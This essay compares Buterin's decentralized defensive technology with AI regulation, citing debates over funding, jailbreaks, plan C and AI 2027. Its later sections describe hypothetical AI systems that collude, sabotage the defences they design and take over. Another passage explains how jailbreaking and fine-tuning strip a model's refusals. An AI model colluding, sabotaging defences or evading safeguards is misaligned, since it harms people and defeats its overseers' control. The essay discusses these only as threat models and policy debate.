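Community Notes, the correction system on X, is an information defence. Its software models each reader's rating of a proposed note as the sum of the average rating, how generous that reader usually is, how well the reader's viewpoint matches the note's, and how helpful the note is apart from these factors. X shows a note only if this helpfulness score is high enough. Approval from a hundred readers in one political camp therefore counts for little, because their shared viewpoint already explains it.

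Buterin expects these tools to help against both human attackers and an AI system that escapes human control. Such a system might hack computers, create a plague or manipulate people, and he proposes cyber, biological and information defences against these threats. A filter traps a virus equally well whether a terrorist or an AI system designed it, so donors can fund filters without waiting for researchers to learn how to make AI systems pursue the right goals.

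### What a defence does to the expected loss

A simple model shows where each kind of spending acts:

expected loss = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success

Access rules, such as licences and export controls, mainly reduce the number of attempts by keeping dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them. Filters and sandboxes reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, and backup power and fast vaccine production reduce the damage if it does. Halving any of these factors halves the loss, so the formula alone is no reason to prefer defences to regulation, and a donor has to work out which factor is cheapest to halve.

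Suppose attackers make 50 attempts a year and a barrier stops 80 percent of them, so ten get through. A second barrier that also stops 80 percent, and fails for unrelated reasons, lets through two of those ten. If each successful attack does $10 million of damage, the two barriers cut the expected loss from $500 million a year to $20 million. Backups that halve the damage from each attack would reduce it to $10 million.

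But barriers often fail together. For instance, two security products may contain the same faulty code. If five of the ten attackers who passed the first barrier exploited that code, all five will pass the second too. The second barrier stops four of the other five, so six attacks succeed instead of two. If all ten used the shared flaw, the second barrier stops none of them. Once the flaw becomes widely known, all 50 attackers can use it, and neither barrier stops anyone. A donor will therefore often do more good by paying for a different kind of barrier than by improving an existing one.

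Two successes a year may be tolerable for credit card theft, but not for engineered pandemics. If both barriers work independently, each attempt has a 4 percent chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. Reducing successes to about one every 60 years would take five independent barriers of this quality. Such independent barriers are hard to find, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses doubt that defences can be good enough in every field that matters.

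Money for preventing attacks also competes with money for recovering from them. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) assumes that some breaches will always happen, and recommends patching certain weaknesses while preparing to work around others, for example by running a system at reduced capacity. Recovery is a good investment for a company whose files a criminal has locked, but it can't reverse deaths from a pandemic.

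### Defences that people can check for themselves

Buterin adds "decentralized" because a government could provide all of these defences centrally, and whoever controls a defence may also be a source of danger. When attacking is easy, he argues, someone can offer protection and then stay in power permanently. *d/acc* gives Covid as an example. Governments had funded research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air. The origin of the virus remains disputed, so the WHO's delay is better evidence for his argument.

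A defence avoids this dependence if users can check that it works, run it themselves and keep it running after its maker closes or turns against them. A secure chip, for example, holds a secret key that identifies a device or its owner. When a bank asks for proof of identity, the chip does the calculation with the key internally and sends out only the result. A hacker who takes over the phone's main software may be able to send the chip requests, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

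Users of a closed chip must trust the manufacturer that the chip has no hidden way in. An open chip has a published design, so independent engineers can search it for flaws and other factories can make it. Publication doesn't prove that the chip in someone's phone matches the design, because the factory might have altered it. To check, inspectors can open a sample of chips, photograph the circuits under a microscope and compare them with the published design. Very few users will do this themselves, but any of them can hire someone to do it.

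Formal verification does something similar for software by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Programmers usually look for mistakes by testing, which covers only the inputs they try. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. A proof derived from the rules of the programming language covers every input. It might establish that a program never makes the mistake of reading past the memory set aside for a message, which lets attackers steal data.

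Such a proof is slow to write, but a small program that anyone can run checks it step by step, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote it, even if that was an AI system. They do have to trust the specification. If nobody specified that a program must not reveal secrets through the time it takes to answer, a verified program may still reveal them. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as described, so verified software running on a compromised chip can still harm its user.

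Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, doubts that openness gives ordinary people much power. Anyone may modify an open-source browser, but only a tiny fraction of people know how, and fewer have the time. He is right about modifying software, and his objection applies even more strongly to chips. It applies less to checking software or chips for backdoors, because one competent outsider who finds one can warn everyone else.

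### From a grant to a defence in use

Before a grant for an open secure chip protects anyone, researchers have to design the chip, engineers have to build a prototype, and a factory has to produce it in quantity. Device makers and their customers then have to adopt it, and someone has to fix its software for years. Markets pay too little for all of this because security is partly a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. Nielsen's example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

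A company that publishes its research bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals, so companies keep such work secret or don't do it. Sandberg notes that academics readily follow funding, so research is probably where a donor has the easiest job. The main risk is that the idea doesn't work.

A working prototype shows that a design is possible, but investors also want to know who will pay for it. Open designs are harder to fund because competitors can copy them. Buterin accepts that avoiding central control rules out many of the usual business models. He finds that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and hardware, are proprietary.

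The first chips are expensive because a few buyers have to cover the cost of setting up a factory line. Prices can fall as production grows. The price of solar modules fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, a rate at which ten doublings would bring it down to 11 percent of where it started. Early buyers of solar modules helped pay for lower prices for later buyers, and a donor can do the same for chips by ordering the first batches. However, solar power needed support for a long time, and not every product gets cheaper so steadily.

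Defensive technology has to be adopted to reduce risk. Securing a computer also protects other people, because criminals use hacked machines to attack them, but the owner pays the full cost. Buyers also can't easily tell which devices are safer. Even an order to adopt a safeguard may achieve little. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks in the 1960s, but officers resented them, installation lagged for years, and according to one account that Sandberg cites, the military may have set the codes to all zeros. Buterin suggests holding owners liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would require a law.

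Attackers keep looking for flaws, so a defence gets weaker when nobody maintains it. Thousands of companies may use the same free software component, and each can wait for another to pay the person who maintains it, which economists call free riding.

Buterin has worked on ways to pay for such projects. In quadratic funding, many people make small donations and a larger donor tops them up, so that each project receives

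(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

where each c is one person's contribution. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which the large donor supplies $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and no top-up. In practice the large donor's budget is limited, so organisers scale the payments down. The formula rewards broad support, but it also rewards publicity, and few people donate to a component they have never heard of.

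Buterin's more recent proposal, deep funding, is meant to find those components. Jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend those judgments to the whole network of projects, and organisers give most weight to the models that best agree with the jurors. Deep funding still depends on someone to supply the money.

A defence can help even if its adoption stalls halfway. Filters in only a third of a city's schools still protect the children in those schools. Partial adoption helps less against an attacker who can choose a target, because he can pick a school without filters.

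### Defences that also help attackers

An AI system that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest that defenders use the most advanced systems to find and fix flaws before similarly capable systems become widely available. This works only if defenders act quickly. If attackers get similar systems in 12 months and a hospital takes 18 months to install a repair, the hospital is exposed for six months.

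Some technologies are much harder to classify than software tools. Nielsen's examples include a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first because retaliation would be less frightening. He has also heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Experts can also badly misjudge a technology. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber.

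Sandberg thinks donors can best predict a technology's effects when it acts directly on the problem and improves in small steps. Air filters easily meet both conditions. In less obvious cases, it is a weakness that any funder can go ahead alone, because one mistaken donor can pay for a tool that nine others were right to refuse.

### Adaptation without a preference for decentralization

Some researchers who work on regulation have reached similar conclusions about defence. Bernardi and four colleagues wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Three of the five were at GovAI, and one of them, Lennart Heim, had also helped make the case for governing AI through chips. They define adaptation as reducing the harm AI does while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Like the critics of compute thresholds, they expect restrictions to become less effective as training gets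 cheaper.

Their framework fits the expected-loss formula closely. "Avoidance" makes harmful uses of AI rarer, "defence" makes them less likely to succeed, and "remedy" limits the damage afterwards. To counter terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, they suggest international agreements to prosecute the attackers, AI tools that find and patch weaknesses, and drills for restarting the grid.

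Adaptation therefore includes laws and institutions as well as technology, and some dangers mainly require legal and institutional changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control in which companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient. Secure chips and air filters would not prevent this. The paper's suggestions include auditing AI systems' decisions and requiring a person to be involved in high-stakes ones.

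The same literature calls a society's ability to cope "resilience", though definitions differ. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to keep assessing risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure resilience to advanced AI, and warns that preserving existing institutions can conflict with changing them to meet a new threat. Such measures are useful to donors, who can easily count the filters sold but can't tell from that count whether a city could get through a pandemic.

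None of this work requires users to be able to run a defence themselves. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage AI companies to provide defensive systems, and want those companies to release their most advanced models in stages to give society time to prepare. If a leading AI company offered hospitals a free but closed tool that repairs their software, that would count as successful adaptation. Buterin would worry that the company could withdraw the tool or use its access to spy on the hospitals, and would rather pay for an open one. But if the open tool took two years longer to build, the hospitals would be easier to attack in the meantime.

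## Why do defensive-technology donors distrust political campaigns and central control?

Buterin is as wary of government control over AI as he is of depending on AI companies, and he distrusts campaigns for it. He gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a fortune, and it then moved into this kind of political work, which he thinks could backfire.

### The SHIB gift

The creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a "meme coin" whose value depends heavily on jokes and publicity, sent Buterin half of all the coins to use his name in their advertising. The price shot up in 2021, and his holding passed $1 billion on paper. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he expected the bubble to burst, so he hurried to swap some SHIB for ether and donated the ether to several causes. He then gave half of the remaining SHIB to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort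 for India, and the other half to FLI.

Buterin assumed that FLI could turn only $10 million to $25 million of its share into cash. That was reasonable at the time. Fortune (2021) valued the gift to the Indian fund, 50 trillion SHIB and 500 ether, at over $1 billion, but the head of the exchange Crypto.com warned that the SHIB market was too thin to absorb so many coins. FLI eventually raised about $500 million, 20 to 50 times what Buterin had expected.

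These are Buterin's own round, unaudited figures. The $500 million is for FLI alone, and the total would be higher with CryptoRelief, which had the other half of the coins to sell. At Fortune's prices, half of the coins would have been worth about $1 billion, so FLI would have raised roughly half of that paper value. FLI also makes grants, so the $500 million is not a measure of its political spending.

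FLI won Buterin over with a plan that covered nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, along with work to promote peace and help people find the truth when others want to mislead them. It later shifted to cultural and political campaigning about AI. According to CryptoPotato, FLI explained that the situation had changed since 2021 because artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was approaching, and that someone had to counter the large AI companies' lobbying money.

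On 13 March 2026 Buterin said on X that his gift didn't mean he agreed with this. He still likes some of what FLI does. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his praise for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supports and which calls for people to stay in charge and warns against AI concentrating power. But he thinks political action on this scale could easily lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that.

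Buterin chose FLI for one programme of work, and his money helped pay for another. Donors can reduce that risk by paying in instalments or restricting how the recipient uses the money. But a group with tightly restricted money can't easily change course, and a plan for AI made in 2021 would have needed many changes by 2026.

### Safeguards that work by refusing

Buterin's most technical objection concerns biological weapons. He describes FLI's main approach as building safeguards into AI models and the machines that make biological material so that they refuse dangerous requests, and he considers this very fragile. People can "jailbreak" a model by wording or disguising a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can also fine-tune it (train it a little more) until it stops refusing.

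An imperfect barrier, like Nielsen's front-door lock, can still be worth having, so this argument needs more than the fact that some people get past the guards. Buterin also has to assume that those people could do great harm, and that donors will pay for guards instead of other protection. Suppose 50 people ask a model for help with a pathogen and five know how to jailbreak it. The guard stops the other 45. If one of the five then posts the method online, all 50 can use it. The developer of a closed model can fix the flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies other people hold.

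Guards on the machines partly answer this. A terrorist with a jailbroken model still has to make the pathogen, and a clever prompt won't necessarily fool a device that checks which genetic sequence the user has ordered. Either the model's refusals or the machine's check can stop an attack that gets past the other, as long as the terrorist can't find an unguarded machine. Buterin objects to "putting all your eggs" into refusals, which leaves room for a donor to fund guards along with the air filters and early detection that he prefers.

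### Campaigns that provoke their opponents

Buterin also expects large, well-funded political campaigns to cause backlashes. This is a reason not to fund them only if a campaign provokes opposition that wouldn't otherwise have appeared, and that opposition does more harm than the campaign does good. FLI answers that the opposition already exists, because AI companies have plenty of money for lobbying and their own reasons to spend it.

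Whether a campaign helps or hurts a bill can depend on whether it provoked the companies' lobbying, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a bill has a 30 percent chance of passing if nobody lobbies, a donor's campaign adds ten percentage points, and the companies' lobbying subtracts 20. If the companies lobby only because the campaign alarmed them, the donor has cut the bill's chances from 30 to 20 percent. If they would have lobbied anyway, the donor has raised its chances from 10 to 20 percent.

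An industry campaign against a bill therefore wouldn't by itself prove Buterin right, since the companies might have run it anyway. His argument is more convincing for a new issue that the companies have so far ignored. When they already lobby on an issue, such as AI chip exports, staying quiet mostly leaves them unopposed.

The size and source of the money can also cause problems. Bitcoinist predicts that donors will demand much clearer reporting when a single gift of cryptocurrency can finance a lobbying operation worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Opponents can easily present such an operation as one rich man's project, even if the donor disagrees with it, as he does here. It would be harder to attack an operation funded by several donors who each gave a moderate sum and disclosed it.

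### From refusals to one approved company

Buterin fears that supporters of guards may call for a ban on open-source AI because anyone can remove the guards from an open-weight model. A ban would still leave several companies with powerful closed models, and some of those companies may be careless. He thinks the next step could be to back one "good-guy" company and prevent everyone else from reaching the same level.

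None of these steps is inevitable. People who find that safeguards fail on open-weight models could spend more on vaccines instead of banning the models. People who support a ban could still want competition among closed developers, and competition authorities exist partly to protect it. The argument works best as a prediction about people who believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that only controlling the models will help, because they would see each failure as a reason for tighter control.

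The laws that advocates have won so far fall far short of central control. The EU doesn't forbid developers from releasing powerful models openly, and California requires disclosures but lets anyone build a model. Illinois will require audits, but competing firms can carry them out, so no single office decides who may develop AI.

Licensing centralizes power far more than disclosure or audits do, because one agency could refuse permission and might favour established companies. Disclosure and audits also cost a small firm more in proportion to its income, though the state laws limit this by covering only the largest developers. So a donor who shares Buterin's fear has a good reason not to fund a campaign for licensing, but a much weaker reason to avoid supporting audits. However, audits and disclosure do less than licensing to stop a company determined to take risks.

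### When companies write the rules

A law can also fail in the opposite way, by giving companies what they want. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its rules or its regulator that they serve the industry instead of the public. A draft federal bill that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shared with Congress in 2026 shows how this could happen with AI.

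In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin says he was disappointed by the draft's limits on the federal government's power to halt the training of a model. The commerce secretary would first have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one particular court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator. Any order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again.

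The draft requires a "present or impending" risk for an order, and Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would clearly qualify. The bill would also bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, get independent evaluations or report incidents, which would cancel most of what the laws in California, Illinois and New York do.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. He finds the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has replied to the critics by listing other decisions the company has made, including its support for SB 53 and export controls and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz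 agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these decisions. They are evidence about the company's motives, but they wouldn't make it easier for a government to get a stop order.

The draft isn't law, so it is evidence only of an attempt to shape the rules. It differs from the danger Buterin describes, because it would give several companies wide freedom rather than put one in charge. It also supports FLI's case for countering the companies, which will bring their drafts to Congress whether or not donors fund anyone to read them. If no independent group could afford lawyers and policy staff, legislators would hear about the 45-day limit mainly from the people who proposed it. Fear of capture is therefore a reason both to avoid creating a powerful agency that companies might take over and to pay for outside experts.

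### Control in the hands of one country

Buterin warns that an attempt by one company or country to dominate AI would "make the rest of the world your enemy". How much other countries should fear this depends on how far the leader can pull ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin said that if all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, that ratio keeps increasing, even if the lead starts small.

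One simple way to model faster growth is to assume that a system's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability. Then

capability at time t = 1 ÷ (1/c − kt)

where c is the starting capability and k sets the pace. Give the follower a starting capability of 1 and the leader 1.1, a lead of 10 percent. By the time the follower has doubled its capability, the lead is 22 percent. When the follower has improved fivefold, the lead is 83 percent, and when it has improved tenfold, the leader is 11 times as capable.

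A government that believed in this kind of growth would have a strong motive to race, steal the leader's AI model or attack its data centres before the gap became too wide to close. But this growth model depends on the leader keeping every improvement to itself. If followers can copy its methods or download comparable open-weight models, the gap may never open. Nobody knows how long such growth could continue either, because a shortage of chips or electricity could slow the leader.

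The argument applies to control by one country, but some supporters of regulation propose that rival countries share control. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander supports such a scheme on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a year-by-year scenario up to 2040 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China regulate AI together. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt the chips at any time.

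Some readers called the proposed AI chip rules an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories that make Xanax and pharmacies that sell it have to register and submit to inspections, and a month's supply still costs about $14. He thinks the chip rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

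The comparison with drug regulation is a good response to people who consider any register of chips tyrannical, but it is a weak defence of the off-switch, because drug regulators cannot close pharmacies in other countries. Under Plan A, a hospital in Brazil that depended on these data centres could lose its software because of a decision in Washington or Beijing. Sharing the switch between rivals may prevent either from dominating the other, but everyone else would still depend on both.

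Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and clean-energy investor, would reject that trade. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk and argues that wide access to AI gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He considers several competing closed developers much safer than one, and thinks open-weight models make a monopoly even less likely. He told his interviewers he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Many governance donors already believe that, so they could agree with nearly everything Naam says about monopoly and dictatorship and still want someone to be able to stop a training run.

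### The argument over plan C

Alexander is also Buterin's opponent in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on 28 November. Although Buterin broke with FLI, the essay's target is a strategy for AI companies, not regulation. It replies to a post in which Alexander criticised "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander wanted to preserve room for a fallback he calls "plan C", and Buterin attacks that fallback.

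In Buterin's summary of plan C, AI companies that care about alignment first try to get as far ahead as possible of companies that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the safety-minded companies agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up, and no step requires a law or a regulator.

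Buterin objects that plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist view that America should win the AI race, because supporters of each believe that they are the good people and should therefore get there first. He bases his argument on Alexander's own earlier idea of an "asymmetric weapon". Honest debate is asymmetric because it favours whoever is right, while violence works equally well for good and bad people. Buterin argues that racing is like violence because any company that thinks well of itself can do it. He adds that in an average conflict both sides may have good reason to think they are right.

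Buterin also has practical objections to Plan C, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The plan assumes that someone can align a very powerful system, that the system's abilities can be separated from its safety, and that the leading company can stay in control under intense pressure. If several companies adopt the plan, they may start to treat one another as threats, because each needs a lead over the rest and only one can have it.

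Some of Alexander's allies want the leading companies to stay ahead for the same reason that worries Buterin. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can afford costly precautions, such as more monitoring or a delay, only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, less careful companies would catch up. Decker's claim about what companies can afford is plausible, but a company can also use its lead for growth or profit, and plan C does not require it to choose safety. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks less is at stake in the near term than most people in this dispute do.

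Alexander prefers a pause to racing. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. But he objects to demanding that the better side give up when bargaining fails. For example, he would like every country to sign a disarmament treaty, but he doesn't think any country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

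Ben Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow a government and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace thinks that if the government stopped the cartels, it obviously shouldn't reward the militia. The comparisons differ in how dangerous it is for the better side to win. A country can keep its weapons as a deterrent without firing them, but a company that wins the AI race will have built the technology everyone feared, and its good intentions won't help if its alignment work fails.

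Alexander and Buterin also define "SURA" differently. Under Alexander's definition, which Zvi quotes, safety-minded companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should quit, and countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others. Buterin defines it as advice to people inside AI companies who think their employer is being reckless, who should leave and explain why to the media and governments. He treats this as one of several respectable choices, along with socially useful work or a dignified exit from the field. His definition leaves out the ban by a single country, the part of SURA that a governance donor would be most likely to campaign for.

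Someone could accept all of Buterin's criticisms of plan C and still fund audits, incident reporting or talks on an AI treaty. Alexander also wants regulation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, he asked readers to support California Governor Gavin Newsom's AI recommendations, especially a possible cap on how fast AI systems may automate AI research. He keeps plan C in reserve because he thinks a global pause probably won't happen. Zvi considers the practical differences between the two camps smaller than they first appear. Governance donors already fund three things that he says would make a global pause easier to achieve: public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology.

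Buterin's criticisms count against political work that protects a favoured company's lead. A campaign for licences that only one or two trusted developers could obtain would, like plan C, depend on faith in good people. Buterin would rather distribute defensive AI tools widely and strengthen institutional checks. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would split a model's parameters between countries so that no organisation held them all. Institutional checks need rules and people to apply them, and he has proposed some rules himself.

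Donors who distrust both governments and AI companies can also fund the people who hold companies to account. Wiblin wants more employees to object loudly or resign in public, and more journalists and experts to expose what companies do wrong. He thinks this has already achieved a lot for little effort, partly because companies are afraid of losing talented staff. A grant for legal advice or a year's salary would make it easier for an engineer to resign and speak out, without giving any agency new power. Such grants would do much less to restrain a company whose engineers think winning the race is right.

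## Why do supporters of regulation think defensive technology is not enough?

Few supporters of AI regulation object to defensive technology such as air filters or secure software. When Nvidia and other American companies launched an alliance in the summer of 2026 to build security tools for defenders, Zvi Mowshowitz called it a good idea in *AI #179 Part 2*. But he and others doubt that such tools will be enough. Some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them, and a superintelligent AI may get past any defence people build. Defences may also arrive too late, and the AI models that defenders want can help criminals too.

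### Attacks that may stay cheap

Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technology development and also explained how it could fail. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls (useful technologies) and some grey ones (mixed blessings), but never a black one, which would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom hypothesises that technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

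Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, and in any large population a few people would want to, even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million wanted to, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, more than enough to destroy the large cities. A more destructive weapon wouldn't have to be so easy to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, only one team would have to succeed for billions to die.

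Partial defences reduce risk less in such a world than the expected-loss formula implies. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number needed is somewhere between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, and a million people are willing. Halving the number willing to 500,000 lowers the chance that there are enough of them from 100 to 95 percent. By the same arithmetic, a barrier that stops half of all attacks would also lower the chance of success only to 95 percent.

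Bostrom still supports speeding up protective technology, because it can give people more time. But he thinks it can't solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage even once both technologies are fully mature. General safety would then require extremely effective policing and global governance. His most extreme illustration is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when someone starts preparing an attack. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also says surveillance on this scale has very serious drawbacks, which he mostly leaves to others to discuss.

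Nielsen calls these technologies "recipes for ruin". He thinks d/acc is very sensible if none exist. If some do, he thinks the only sensible way to govern them is to ensure that people never learn them, and d/acc includes no plan for that.

Biology may be the most pressing area in which defences would come too slowly. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing the US Covid vaccine programme.

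Buterin answers in a July 2025 essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, reposted it on LessWrong with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Buterin wants to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting attackers. He argues that universal surveillance would need one dominant power, which rival countries won't accept, and that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo replies that hunting attackers is sometimes the only option, just as police catch murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible.

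Buterin also disputes that biology favours the attacker. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, fast testing threefold, and general immune boosts 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, so someone with a disease as contagious as measles, who might otherwise infect 15 others, would infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. These are rough guesses, and they assume that each measure works equally well alongside the others. He admits that they don't cover "mirror life", microbes made of mirror-image molecules. Still, researchers can test much of this by fitting out some buildings and counting infections, which they can't do for Bostrom's urn.

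### The AI 2027 exchange

Buterin wrote the essay in reply to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Scott Alexander helped write. In it, the fictional American company OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By early 2027 AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, and by the end of the year they have produced superintelligence. The story has two endings, and its writers say they were trying to predict events, not recommend anything.

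In the darker ending, OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment. The American and Chinese AI systems make a deal with each other, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides people are an obstacle. It releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray, after which drones kill the survivors.

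Buterin accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences hardly improve. The scenario forecasts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks people with medicine that advanced would probably also have a wearable device that could make and inject treatments for a new infection on the spot. Sensors that read the genes of unfamiliar viruses in the air could raise the alarm before the spray came.

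He thinks computer security will eventually favour defenders too. Once developers have AI that finds software flaws, they can run it on their code before release and fix what it finds. He supports this with a chart of falling error rates in carefully written software, but the numbers come from a survey he had an AI model compile. He also admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. His other argument starts from the scenario's own premise of 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. If those copies couldn't write software without such flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

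Buterin wants people to counter manipulation with an AI on their own devices that acts in their interests and warns them when someone is trying to mislead them. His example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. Getting everyone to use such a tool within a few years would be very hard, so he would start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

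He doesn't claim that people would win easily. His defences need police and armies that Consensus-1 doesn't control, computers it can't hack all at once, and a public it hasn't persuaded to stop defending itself. But he thinks defences could help even if they only made it likely that an attack would partly fail, because an already powerful AI might not risk it.

Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, which the writers kept simple to save space. He also concedes that a friendly AI of similar ability could block any particular plan, including the biological one. But nobody in his scenario has such an AI. During 2028, the leading companies buy, partner with or crush their competitors, so the AI systems that cure cancer are the same ones that later kill everyone. This answers Buterin's charge that the scenario is inconsistent, but it also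 means the dark ending depends heavily on a few companies taking over the whole field.

### When the attacker also builds the defences

Defensive technology may not work against AI systems that design it themselves. A criminal trying to get past an air filter usually faces one that someone else designed, but in *AI 2027* the best AI systems design nearly everything, and they are all on the same side. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, points out in a comment on Kokotajlo's repost that these systems could fail to develop any defence that would stop them, or produce a bad version. Another commenter, Viliam, suggests that an AI could invent a virus and then sell filters that stop every virus except that one.

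The researcher Tom Davidson thinks people could catch this sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for the same. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop. Kokotajlo doubts that staff would agree on what the evidence meant. He says outside experts could easily list reforms that OpenAI should make to avoid concentrating power, but the absence of those reforms hasn't convinced everyone that OpenAI is dangerous. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thinks the check would have a substantial effect if the whole company took part. Kokotajlo accepts that, but in his scenario the company's leaders trust their AI and only a few junior employees are worried.

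Kokotajlo also thinks that people with good defences could survive but still lose the war. If France protected its power grid and networks from a superintelligent hacker, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. He thinks the most powerful AI systems must be aligned to avoid disaster, though less powerful ones perhaps need not be.

The size of the leader's advantage therefore matters. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AI systems six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI, but he expects the extra work of alignment to put a careful company further behind than that. Davidson is less worried about a six-month gap, because a takeover and the defences against it would both take years of physical construction. He sees this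 as a reason not to merge all the work into one project.

The AI Futures Project has also written a scenario with a closer race. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind. The project chose this setup because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. This scenario is much closer to the world Buterin has in mind.

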